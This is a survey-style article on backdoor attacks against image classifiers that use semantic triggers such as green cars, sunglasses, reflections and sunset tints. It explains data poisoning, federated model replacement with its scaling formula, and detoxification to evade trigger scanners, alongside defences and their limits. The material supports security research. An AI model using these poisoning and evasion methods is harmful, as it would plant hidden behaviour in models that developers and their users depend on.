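# Semantic and natural-feature triggers for image classifier backdoors

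## What is a semantic trigger, and how does it differ from a stamped-on pattern?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car", "frog" or "stop sign". The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, whose answers depend on many adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by training. They collect a large set of labelled images and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Then they test the network on labelled images that they held back. Because the network learns only from the training examples, anyone who can tamper with them can influence which images it labels "car". Security researchers call such tampering data poisoning.

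Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, though they can also tamper with the training code or the weights. A backdoored model classifies images normally unless they contain a certain feature, called the trigger, in which case it returns a target class chosen by the attacker. The trigger may be an artificial pattern stamped onto the image, or it may be a semantic trigger, which is image content that a person would recognise and could name, such as an object, an attribute, a kind of scene or a lighting effect.

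### The original patch attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated a backdoor attack that much later work builds on. They assumed a user who outsources training to a cloud provider, or downloads a finished model, and checks only its accuracy on held-back images. Their first network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a small standard dataset. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. With the single pixel, they tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. On ordinary digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered copies. On digits with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's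 chosen label at least 99.91% of the time.

They then pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto training photographs of stop signs and relabelled the results as speed-limit signs. The trained networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a variant that assigned marked signs to random wrong classes, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present, in effect forming a small sticker detector.

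Gu and colleagues placed the bright pixels in the bottom right corner after checking that this corner is dark in every ordinary digit, so the trigger could not appear by chance. An attacker who uses a semantic trigger, such as a green car, has no such guarantee, because green cars also appear in ordinary photos.

### Poison rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a training set holds 50,000 photographs in ten equal classes, and 50 of them show green cars. An attacker changes the labels on those 50 from "car" to "frog". The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker altered, which here is 50 out of 50,000, or 0.1%. This is low for the field. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the rates in about twenty attack papers, which range from 0.5% to 50%.

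Papers calculate the poisoning rate from different totals. Abad and colleagues divide by the size of the original training set. Others leave out the target class, which would make the toy figure 50 out of 45,000, or 0.11%. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the digit set and kept the originals, so a nominal 10% is only about 9% of the enlarged set. These differences are small at low rates, but they make exact comparisons harder.

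Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If a test set has 10,000 images, including ten green cars, and the backdoored model labels nine of those cars as frogs, the target class, the ASR is 90%. The nine mistakes lower clean accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

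The words "from other classes" exclude pictures of real frogs, which the model should label "frog" with or without a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over the whole test distribution, so an accurate model with ten equal-sized classes would score around 10% even without a backdoor. ASR is also harder to measure precisely for semantic triggers. A tester can stamp a patch on every test image and get thousands of trials, but can only test a green-car trigger on the green cars already in the dataset. If there are ten, a single image changes the ASR by ten percentage points.

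### Whether anyone has to change the picture

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) defines semantic backdoors as those that produce the attacker's output on unmodified digital inputs. One of its examples is a model that labels every purple car, or every car with a racing stripe, as a bird. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own private data and a server averages the results.

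Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, turned this into a general distinction. Let X be the set of inputs that belong to the model's ordinary task, and X* the set of inputs that contain the trigger. With a stamped pattern, the two sets do not overlap. No ordinary photograph carries the pattern, so each time the attacker wants the backdoor to fire, they must apply a transformation μ to an image x and submit μ(x). This is inference-time modification, a change the attacker makes to the image, or to the scene it shows, when the trained model is in use. With a semantic trigger, X* lies inside X, so some ordinary inputs already contain the trigger and the attacker does not need to modify them.

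On inputs in X*, the correct answer differs from the backdoor's answer, and the model can give only one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore require X* to be a small subset of X. If green cars make up 0.1% of all images, a perfect backdoor lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.1 points. If the trigger were a patch of blue sky that appeared in 30% of images, a perfect backdoor could lower clean accuracy by up to 30 points, and the first validation test would reveal it. A stamped pattern is not subject to this limit because the ordinary test set contains no stamped images.

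Rarity also leaves the attacker short of training examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore let the attacker use μ to create triggered training examples, as long as μ isn't needed after training. They demonstrated this on text, using malicious training code that inserted the name of the film director Ed Wood at random places in film reviews and labeled those reviews positive. Accuracy on the backdoor task rose from 53% to 98%, and the model classified unedited negative reviews that mentioned Ed Wood as positive.

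Definitions of a semantic trigger differ on physical objects. The 2018 paper counts a special hat or pair of glasses as a semantic trigger, since nobody edits the digital image. The 2020 paper, which shares two authors with it, groups physical objects with pixel patterns, since somebody has to carry the object into the scene. More recent work tends to classify triggers by content. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) divides triggers into artificial ones and semantic ones, which exploit natural features of the input, and Abbasi and colleagues list glasses and similar accessories as semantic. It seems best to separate a trigger's content from the effort of supplying it. Sunglasses are meaningful content whether an attacker modifies the scene by putting them on or a passer-by was already wearing them.

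Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a pixel-pattern backdoor is strictly weaker than an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that an unpoisoned model misclassifies it. Both require the attacker to alter the input, but the backdoor also requires poisoning the model. A semantic backdoor works on inputs the attacker hasn't altered. In their example, an attacker wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without a backdoor, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. With one, every car that runs the model misreads every unaltered copy of the advertisement.

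"Strictly" is probably too strong. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov repeat the criticism, but they also show that a backdoor can switch a model to a different task, or work with a change to one pixel, which is much smaller than known adversarial patches. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) objects from the other direction to an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2022, in which the trigger is a set of things that appear together in a photograph, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The paper does not accept this as a traditional backdoor attack because the attacker cannot produce the trigger on demand in any image they like. The two sides seem to have different attackers in mind. Someone who wants to get past one particular camera needs a trigger that works on command, while someone who wants widespread errors with no further effort needs one that occurs without their help.

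### Dirty-label, clean-label and clean-image poisoning

An attacker can corrupt the training images, their labels, or both. In dirty-label poisoning, the method BadNets uses, the attacker corrupts both, for instance by pasting a sticker onto a photograph of a dog and labelling it "frog".

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. The frog with the sticker, or with a fainter alteration, is still a frog, so a person who checks labels against pictures finds no mistakes. However, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, such attacks need a higher poison rate and still reach a lower ASR.

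In clean-image poisoning, the attacker changes only labels. The photograph of the green car is unaltered, but its label now reads "frog". The method suits an attacker who works for a labelling contractor, because many companies collect their own images and send them out for annotation. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) adds knowledge distillation, where one model's outputs serve as training labels for another, as a second way for outsiders to control labels without controlling images. Inspecting the images for tampering cannot reveal the attack, because only the labels have changed. Standard notation does not quite fit this case, since the survey by Abbasi and colleagues writes every poisoned example as an image to which the attacker has applied a trigger.

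### Altered in training, altered in use

An attacker can plant a backdoor with altered or unaltered training images, and the backdoor may or may not need an altered image to fire. All four combinations occur, so a backdoor planted with unaltered images may still need an altered image to set it off, and a semantic trigger does not imply that the training images were unaltered.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) give a counterexample to the first assumption in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered no training images. The backdoor worked on 99.4% of test images with the trigger, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 1.8%. But the attacker designed the trigger, and someone has to apply it to each image when the classifier is in use.

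A semantic trigger can also be used with dirty-label poisoning, as Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) show in *Beyond Corner Patches*. They attacked a model that sorts portraits by hair colour. They used an image-editing program that follows written instructions to add black sunglasses to some of the training portraits, then relabelled those portraits with the target class. They suggest that a grey-haired person could later activate the backdoor by wearing sunglasses in front of the camera. However, their test portraits were also edited, so they expect the attack to work on genuine photographs but have not measured this. Their second trigger, a small blue cap symbol above a stop sign, is less likely to occur by chance, so an attacker would presumably have to put it there.

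| | Someone must alter the image or scene in use | An untouched image is enough in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Images altered in training** | Bright pixels on digits, stickers on stop signs (Gu and colleagues) | Sunglasses edited into portraits (Herath and colleagues; tested on edited portraits only) |
| **Images unaltered in training, labels changed** | Attacker's own trigger, planted through 2% of the labels (Jha and colleagues) | Cars of a rare colour, labelled as birds (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) |

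Some attacks fit two cells. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, the trigger is a high score on a weighted sum of the pixel values in one corner of the image. The attacker relabels the training images that score highest. The backdoor then fires on any photograph that scores high enough, and the attacker can push other photographs over the threshold with a change too slight to see. The paper therefore proposes two success rates, natural and manual. This trigger occurs naturally in untouched photographs, but it isn't semantic, because no person looking at them could say what they have in common.

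### Two meanings of "semantic backdoor"

In the examples so far, a semantic trigger is a feature within the task's own images. A green car still belongs in the classifier's "car" class, but the backdoor overrides that answer. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) apply the term to images from outside the task. They imagine a consumer-protection authority that orders a model from a training provider, as a mystery shopper would, and checks whether the provider has inserted a backdoor. To build test cases, they took one class of CIFAR-10 and added all the images from a randomly chosen group of categories in CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with different contents. For example, adding fish images to the truck class would train the model to classify fish as trucks.

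In this version, the whole foreign category of fish serves as the trigger, rather than any particular feature of a fish. The triggered inputs are natural photographs, but in the notation of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov they lie outside X, as stamped images do. They don't need to be rare, because the ordinary test set contains no fish and so the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy there. The meaning of ASR also changes slightly. A fish has no correct label among the ten classes, so Berta and colleagues count the share of backdoor inputs that the model assigns to the poisoned class.

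Researchers have not settled on either usage. Berta and colleagues give green cars as an example of a semantic backdoor, but describe such backdoors as responses to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the task's own data. Herath and colleagues, writing a few months later, require a semantic trigger to be in-distribution. The difference matters most for claims about defences. A method that detects a foreign category because its images are out-of-distribution for a clean model may miss green cars, so success on one kind of backdoor is weak evidence of success on the other.

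## How can a rare kind of object be a trigger with nothing added to the image?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of a semantic trigger in images in 2018. They looked through CIFAR-10 for unusual cars and chose three features: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21 images) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12 images). In separate experiments, they relabelled each group as "bird". The wall isn't part of the car, so a trigger can be in the background rather than on the object the model misclassifies.

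They kept three images from each group for testing, which left the attacker 27, 18 or 9 to train on, in a dataset with 5,000 training images per class. To compensate for having so few, they added slight random noise to the attacker's images. Each batch of 64 training images contained 20 of the mislabelled cars and 44 ordinary images with correct labels, so that the model would learn to treat the unusual cars differently from everything else.

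The attacker in this experiment controlled one participant in federated learning. In each round, the server sends the current joint model to a few randomly chosen participants. They train it further and return their versions, which the server combines. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker had complete control of its participant, including the data, the training procedure and the weights sent back, but had no influence on the server or the other participants.

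### Model replacement

If the attacker simply trains on mislabelled cars and returns the result, the attack fails. The server combines the attacker's model with nine honest ones, which dilutes the backdoor, and later rounds erase what is left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got round this by working backwards from the server's formula. Let G be the current joint model, L₁ to Lₘ the models that the m chosen participants return, n the total number of participants, and η a learning rate that the server sets. The new joint model is

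G′ = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + … + (Lₘ − G)].

The attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants G′ to equal X. When the joint model has almost finished learning, the honest participants change it only slightly and in different directions, so their contributions roughly cancel out. That leaves G′ ≈ G + (η/n)(Lₘ − G), where Lₘ is the attacker's submission. Setting this equal to X and solving gives

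Lₘ ≈ G + (n/η)(X − G).

The attacker therefore multiplies the difference between the backdoored model and the joint model by n/η before sending it. In the experiment n was 100 and η was 1, so the factor was 100. Suppose one weight in the joint model is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.60. If the attacker submits 0.60, the server adds a hundredth of the difference and the weight becomes 0.501. If the attacker submits 10.50, the server adds a hundredth of 10 and the weight becomes 0.60. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the factor round by round and watch how well the backdoor works.

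After one attacker took part in one round, the joint model classified almost 100% of the triggered test images as birds, with no loss of accuracy on the ordinary task. Data poisoning without the scaling failed to plant a backdoor in a single round. When attackers could take part repeatedly over 100 rounds, one who controlled 1% of the participants and used the scaling had the same average success as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data.

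The researchers followed the model for 95 rounds after the single attack. The success rate gradually declined, with an early dip and recovery that they attribute to the attacker's small training steps. Small steps keep the backdoored model close to the old joint model, where most nearby models lack the backdoor, so the next honest updates tend to weaken the backdoor. The striped wall worked better as a trigger than green cars did. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars resemble the honest participants' images more closely, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner. They measured how long backdoors last more closely in a text model that suggests the next word. There, even a weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds, and backdoors that the attacker planted near the end of training lasted much longer than those planted early.

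The figure of almost 100% comes from very few cars. The 1,000 test images were rotated and cropped versions of the three that the researchers had held back. *PRECAD* (2021), which proposes a defence for federated learning, similarly tests the striped-wall backdoor on 1,000 variants of four photographs. Both tests show that the backdoor survives changes of angle and framing, but they are weak evidence about green cars or striped walls in general.

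### Edge-case backdoors

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) looked for triggers outside the standard dataset. They define an edge-case set as labelled examples whose inputs come from the tail of the task's data distribution, meaning that each input has a probability of at most p, where p is small but greater than zero. They exclude p = 0 because defenders can more easily detect inputs that are wholly foreign to the task.

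Wang and colleagues' main image trigger was an aeroplane in Southwest Airlines livery, which they falsely labelled "truck". CIFAR-10 has an aeroplane class but, they report, no Southwest planes. They downloaded 245 photographs, shrank them to CIFAR-10's size, and kept 49 for testing. Rotating each picture gave them 784 training and 196 test images. They also labelled sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones, and gave photographs of people in traditional Cretan costume a random label from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

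The weakest attacker considered can only replace the data on a participant's device, which then trains on it as usual. A stronger attacker also controls the training, and repeatedly pulls its local model back to within a fixed distance of the joint model so that the update never looks unusually large. This attacker can also combine the limit with model replacement, keeping the update small enough to stay within bounds after scaling.

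In simulations on several tasks, Wang and colleagues could plant backdoors when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious. The attackers who limited their updates got past every defence in the main comparison after the researchers tuned the limit. The attacker who controlled only data got past a rule that shrinks large updates. That attacker was stopped by Krum, which accepts only the update closest to the others, and by Multi-Krum, which accepts several.

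Krum rejected the attacker's updates, but it also rejected those of some honest participants. When Wang and colleagues gave some honest participants correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected their updates. In another test, an honest participant had 588 photographs of WOW Airlines planes, all labelled "airplane". Krum rejected this participant's updates too, and the joint model classified those planes poorly. A server that discards unusual updates may therefore discard those trained on the correct examples that would have counteracted the false label.

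### Subpopulation poisoning

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can only add examples to a training set, for instance by posting images online for developers to collect. The attacker cannot see the real training data or the finished model's weights, but has a separate sample from the same source and enough computing power to train a similar model.

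The attacker chooses a filter, a function that returns 1 for members of the subpopulation and 0 for everything else. Jagielski and colleagues compare a model trained on the poisoned data with one trained on clean data. The poisoned model's extra error on the subpopulation is the target damage, and its extra error on everything else is the collateral damage. Target damage differs from ASR because it counts any wrong answer, whether or not the attacker chose it, and subtracts mistakes the clean model also makes.

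An attacker can choose the subpopulation in two ways. *FeatureMatch* uses annotations, such as the colour of each car or the age of each person, and selects every example with a particular combination. *ClusterMatch* needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on their own sample, records the activity in its last layer for each image, compresses each record to ten numbers, and uses a standard clustering algorithm to sort the images into 100 groups. With either method, the attacker takes images from the chosen group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data, without needing to alter the images.

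Jagielski and colleagues tested both methods on a network that classifies faces by gender. For FeatureMatch, they defined groups by recorded race and age. They added two mislabelled images for each image in the targeted group. Across the five worst-affected groups, FeatureMatch raised the error rate by an average of 19.2 percentage points and ClusterMatch by 33.5. The classifier received only pixels, so it must have learned visual features that track race and age, even though it was trained only to classify gender.

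The CIFAR-10 attack targeted a larger network that had been trained on ImageNet and then had all its layers fine-tuned on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. ClusterMatch raised the error rate on one cluster by 74 percentage points by adding 126 images, about 0.5% of that training set. Across the five worst-hit of 100 clusters, adding one mislabelled image per cluster member raised the error rate by an average of 61.6 points on the targeted cluster and about 1.3 points on other images. An attacker who chose a cluster at random would usually do less damage.

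Bagdasaryan and colleagues held out three green cars in their 2018 attack, too few to show much about green cars in general. Jagielski and colleagues say, not quite correctly, that the attack had no held-out green cars, and they see their own test on unseen group members as an advance. Their clusters do provide a better test of whether a false label spreads to new members of a group.

### Why rarity helps the attacker

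A rare trigger lowers clean accuracy too little for the ordinary test to reveal it. *PRECAD* counts only four cars pictured with striped walls among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, so misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points. A developer would have to test these cars separately, and has no reason to do so without already suspecting them.

When an object is rare, the training data also contains few correctly labelled examples of it to counter the false label. Jagielski and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised two-class learner that assigns one label to each subpopulation. If n training examples are divided into k subpopulations, the smallest contains at most n/k of them. An attacker who adds n/k examples of that subpopulation with the opposite label can match the number of correct ones and make the learner's label for it unreliable.

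The theorem also shows that if the smallest subpopulation makes up a known share w of the distribution, fewer than 2wn added examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). In a training set of 50,000 images where green cars have a share of 0.06%, about 30 images would show green cars, and fewer than 60 mislabelled ones would almost certainly be enough. For a feature in 30% of images, the same bound is 30,000. On real networks, however, Jagielski and colleagues never drove a subpopulation's accuracy to zero, even with two mislabelled examples for each genuine one.

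Wang and colleagues directly tested how contradictory labels affect the attack by dividing the edge-case images between the attacker and honest participants, who labelled them correctly. The attack was strongest when the attacker held all the images. It weakened as honest participants received more, though it remained fairly strong at an even split. Wang and colleagues think that honest training on these images erases the backdoor.

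Many federated experiments are designed so that only the attacker has images with the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged their data this way. They say the attack also succeeds when honest participants have similar images, but that the joint model then forgets it faster. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) describes a stricter set-up, which removes images of cars with striped backgrounds from the participants' ordinary training data and from the test set. This makes the trigger unique, but it also removes the few images that could have corrected the backdoor or revealed it. Such tests probably overstate how long a natural trigger would keep working among real users, some of whom would have images that contain it.

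### What limits the attack

The rarer the trigger, the harder it is for the attacker to collect enough examples. Nine photographs of striped walls were enough with model replacement, but that attacker could train on them as often as they liked and then overwrite the joint model. Wang and colleagues found that having too few edge-case images in the attacker's data weakened the attack, and they recommend that more than half of the data be edge-case images. Rarity also limits the attack's effect. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 clusters, some clusters had no members in the test set, so a backdoor for one of those would almost never be triggered.

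The model must also be able to distinguish the chosen images from the rest of their class. Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this when a backdoor changes only one layer of a network. Let h be the layer's input for an ordinary image and h* its input for a triggered one. The attacker wants to add a change Δ to the layer's weights that keeps the output for the ordinary image the same, so Δh = 0, and shifts the output for the triggered image by v, the amount that produces the false label, so Δh* = v. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives Δ(h* − h) = v, so the size of Δ must be at least the size of v divided by the distance between h* and h. If the network represents the two images almost identically, the attacker has to make a very large change to the weights, which is likely to damage the network's other answers.

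The clustering results fit this account. When Jagielski and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 images by their raw pixels, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 18.7 points of accuracy. When they clustered by the last layer of a small network with the same design as the victim's, the average loss was 32.7 points. Later layers generally produced larger losses than earlier ones. Against the larger network, clusters from a matching network produced an average loss of 61.6 points in the five worst-hit groups, while clusters from a different kind of network produced only about 16. A group that looks natural to a person, or that another model represents as a group, may be hard to attack if the victim doesn't represent it that way.

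Wang and colleagues found the Southwest backdoor easier to plant in a wider version of their network and harder in a narrower one, and Jagielski and colleagues' attacks generally did more damage to larger models. A developer could choose a small model for protection, but it would be less accurate on the ordinary task.

### Making the examples instead of finding them

An attacker who lacks photographs containing the trigger can make them by editing existing ones. Herath and colleagues made their sunglasses and blue-cap images this way, and manually discarded those with obvious flaws. For the hair-colour task, they divided 8,000 portraits among eight participants, two of them malicious. Each malicious participant had 300 portraits with added sunglasses and the false label "black hair". For the traffic-sign task, each malicious participant had 100 edited stop signs.

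Adding sunglasses to a portrait with an image editor produces a pair of images, with and without the trigger, which collected photographs of green cars don't provide. Herath and colleagues' method, SABLE, uses these pairs to train the model to classify the original correctly and the edited copy as the target class. It adds a penalty when the network's internal representations of the two versions are too close, which teaches the network to separate them by the sunglasses rather than by the face or background. Another penalty keeps the malicious participant's weights near those of the joint model, so the server is less likely to reject the update.

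They compared SABLE with a simpler attack that trains on the same kind of mislabelled images without these penalties. The results below are for one of their two network designs on the hair-colour task.

| How the server combines updates | ASR, simpler attack | ASR, SABLE | Clean accuracy, simpler attack | Clean accuracy, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2% | 81.3% | 85.2% | 84.5% |
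| Trimmed Mean (drops extreme values of each weight) | 80.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Multi-Krum (keeps the updates closest to the others) | 52.1% | 84.5% | 89.9% | 79.5% |
| FLAME (clusters updates and filters suspicious ones) | 59.3% | 59.8% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| FilterFL (looks for backdoor components in updates) | 62.1% | 87.8% | 86.3% | 82.6% |

SABLE's clearest gains are under Multi-Krum and FilterFL. Under Multi-Krum it also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points compared with the simpler attack, which a developer might notice. On traffic signs under Multi-Krum, it raised the ASR from 63.4% to 98.4%. Its gain under plain averaging is smaller than the variation between measurements and disappears with the second network design. The comparison does not show that SABLE beats model replacement, because Herath and colleagues set the simpler attack's scaling factor to 1 to keep its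 updates from standing out. This removes the step that made the 2018 attack work in a single round.

With editing, the attacker no longer depends on what the dataset contains and can add the same attribute to many people. However, the training images are now altered, so someone who could inspect them might find traces of the editing program. The model might also learn those traces as well as the sunglasses, and testing it on images from the same program would not show which one activates the backdoor. Sunglasses are also much more common than green cars, so honest participants are more likely to hold correctly labelled examples that weaken the backdoor, and strangers in sunglasses are more likely to set it off by accident.

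### Does the attacker have to be inside the training process?

The federated results require an attacker who controls at least one participant's device. For model replacement, the attacker must also alter the weights and know roughly how the server will combine them. Someone who only adds a few mislabelled photographs to a company's dataset can do none of this, so a success rate near 100% after a single round is weak evidence of how well their attack would work.

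Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that federated learning is designed to accept unknown participants. A system that trains on thousands or millions of phones cannot guarantee that no attacker controls any of them, and the designers of federated learning have acknowledged this threat. Many systems also protect users' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual updates from the server, which prevents the server from picking out a malicious one. They add that an attack, like a software vulnerability, can be dangerous without working every time.

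Even if a participant is malicious, simple precautions might stop the attack. According to Wang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that a server can largely stop model replacement by shrinking large updates and adding a little random noise, without inspecting individual participants' models. The edge-case attacks were designed partly to get around this defence by keeping their updates within the size limit from the start. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding more noise suppressed the Southwest backdoor but also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and most of all on correctly labelled Southwest planes. They don't claim that their attack defeats every defence.

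The share of malicious participants also differs greatly between experiments. In the main experiments of Herath et al., two of the eight participants were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. That share might be realistic for a few hospitals training a model together, but it would be very large for a network of phones. The attacks of Bagdasaryan et al. and Wang et al., which worked with about 1% malicious participants or less, are better evidence about large networks.

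Subpopulation poisoning answers the objection more directly, because the attacker only contributes data. However, its effect is weaker and less predictable, and Jagielski and colleagues still assume that the attacker has a good sample of similar data and, for their best results, knows the model's design. They also concede that their impossibility theorem covers only automatic defences. A developer could catch the attack by checking accuracy group by group on a varied, carefully annotated set of test images, provided the annotations happen to pick out the right group.

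In the mystery-shopping scenario of Berta and colleagues, the insider is the company that trains the model. It controls every step and has no honest participants to override, so it doesn't need model replacement. Berta and colleagues think an outsider would struggle to plant their kind of backdoor by publishing poisoned data, because its triggers are unrelated to the task. Green cars are easier to add unnoticed, since a dataset of vehicles ought to contain some.

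## Do reflections, shadows, weather, colours and textures work as triggers?

A green-car trigger only works on pictures of cars, but an attacker can use a reflection or the light of a sunset as a trigger in images from every class. People who see these effects are also unlikely to suspect tampering, because ordinary photographs often contain them.

### Reflections

Liu, Ma and colleagues introduced a reflection attack called Refool in *Reflection Backdoor* (2020). They imitate a photograph taken through glass, which shows the scene behind the glass together with a faint reflection of the scene in front of it. Their formula is

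x_adv = x + k ⊗ x_R.

Here x is the original image, x_R is another photograph that supplies the reflection, and k is a small grid of weights called a kernel. The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of x_R with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours. The attacker adds the result to x, pixel by pixel.

Different kernels produce three kinds of reflection. When the scene and the reflection are both in focus, the kernel k is a single number that makes the reflection fainter. If a pixel has a brightness of 120 in the original and 200 in the reflected photograph, and k is 0.2, the new brightness is 120 + 0.2 × 200 = 160. When the reflected objects and the scene behind the glass are at different distances, the reflection is out of focus. The kernel then has its largest weight in the centre and smaller weights towards the edges, so it spreads each point of light over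 neighbouring pixels. Thick glass produces a double image, or ghost, because light bounces off both its front and back surfaces. In this case the kernel has two separate weights, which give two copies of the reflection a few pixels apart.

Some reflections work better than others, so the attacker tests many candidates on their own network. All candidates start with the same score. In each round, the attacker adds the highest-scoring reflections to images of the target class, trains a network on the result, and counts how often each reflection makes the network assign other images to the target class. These counts become the new scores. Candidates that the attacker didn't try in that round receive the median score, so they can replace poor performers in the next round. The attacker uses the final selection to poison training images and later to activate the backdoor.

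Refool is a clean-label attack, which suits reflections because the label "stop sign" is still correct when the sign is seen through glass. The chosen reflections appear only with the target label, so the network learns to associate them with it. They also obscure part of the original image, which presumably makes the network rely on them more. The poison rate can't exceed the target class's share of the training set, which would be 10% with ten classes of equal size.

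Liu and colleagues tested Refool on three sets of traffic signs, a set of public figures' faces and part of ImageNet. They altered at most about 3.3% of the training images. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from roughly 75% to 92%, and clean accuracy changed little. Jiang, Li and colleagues later tested Refool on CIFAR-10 in *Color Backdoor*. They measured an ASR of 92.5%, and clean accuracy was about 1.4 percentage points lower than an unpoisoned network's.

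A more recent reflection attack targets vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added faint reflections to driving scenes to make two such models delay their answers with a long, irrelevant preamble. The attack succeeded on between 0% and 46% of triggered inputs, depending on the model, the preamble and the reflected object.

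### A sunset look

In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a trigger that changes the whole image, making an ordinary photograph look like one taken at sunset. They assume a stronger attacker than in Refool, one who trains the model and then publishes it for others to download.

The sunset images came from a CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert images from one style to another without matching pairs of photographs. Its training data consisted of 250 sunset photographs from a public weather dataset and 10% of the images in each of the classifier's classes. One network converts ordinary images into sunset images, and another converts them back. Two more networks learn to distinguish converted images from real ones, and their feedback trains the converters to produce realistic results. An image that goes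 through both conversions must also come out nearly unchanged, so the converters have to preserve its content. The attacker keeps the first converter secret and uses it for both poisoning and triggering. This converter changes the pixels of each image differently, so the trigger has no fixed pattern.

Cheng and colleagues added sunset images with the target label to the training data. The classifier soon reached a high ASR, but it had learned something simpler than a sunset. The converted images had a purplish tint, and a plain purple colour filter also activated the backdoor. Scanning programs can find simple triggers like this one, so the researchers added a procedure they call detoxification:

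1. Compare each neuron's activity on ordinary images with its activity on their sunset versions. Mark the neuron as compromised if the increase is large relative to both its own ordinary activity and the highest activity in its layer.
2. Train a small image-altering network to find a change that strongly activates the compromised neurons and produces the target class. The change should have little effect on the other neurons or on how the image looks.
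3. Apply this change to ordinary images, give them their correct labels, and retrain the classifier on them. It learns, for example, that a purple tint alone does not indicate the target class.
4. Repeat until step 2 no longer finds a simple change.

The first two rounds mainly found colour filters, and the third found subtler changes. In one traffic-sign network, the number of compromised neurons fell as the rounds went on, especially in the early layers, which generally respond to simpler features. The whole attack took a few hours on a consumer graphics card, most of them spent training the CycleGAN.

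The table gives their results for nine networks after the initial poisoning, on 200 test images for each application. GTSRB is a German traffic-sign dataset, and VGG-Face is a dataset of face images.

| Dataset | Networks | Clean accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy after attack | ASR | Unpoisoned networks' accuracy on sunset images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 91.4–92.5% | 91.6–93.0% | 97.8–98.5% | 55–61% |
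| GTSRB | 3 | 96.3–97.3% | 96.6–96.9% | 98.9–99.9% | 58–88% |
| VGG-Face | 2 | 81.9–83.1% | 79.4–80.7% | 85.2–92.0% | 74–81% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 65% |

The attack success rate and clean accuracy of the six networks trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB fluctuated only slightly during detoxification, so the classifiers could learn the subtler trigger about as well as the purple tint.

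The last column shows that the sunset effect causes many errors even without a backdoor. Cheng and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the unpoisoned networks had seen no sunset images in training. Those networks generally did worse on images with Refool's reflections, classifying only 41% to 67% correctly. An attacker could often get a wrong answer from these effects alone, but the backdoor lets the attacker choose which one.

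### A uniform colour shift

The kind of colour shortcut that Cheng and colleagues tried to remove can also be a trigger. In Jiang and colleagues' 2023 attack, the attacker adds the same three numbers to the colour values of every pixel, which gives the whole image a slight tint. The attacker gives the tinted training images the target label, but has no control over how the developer trains the model.

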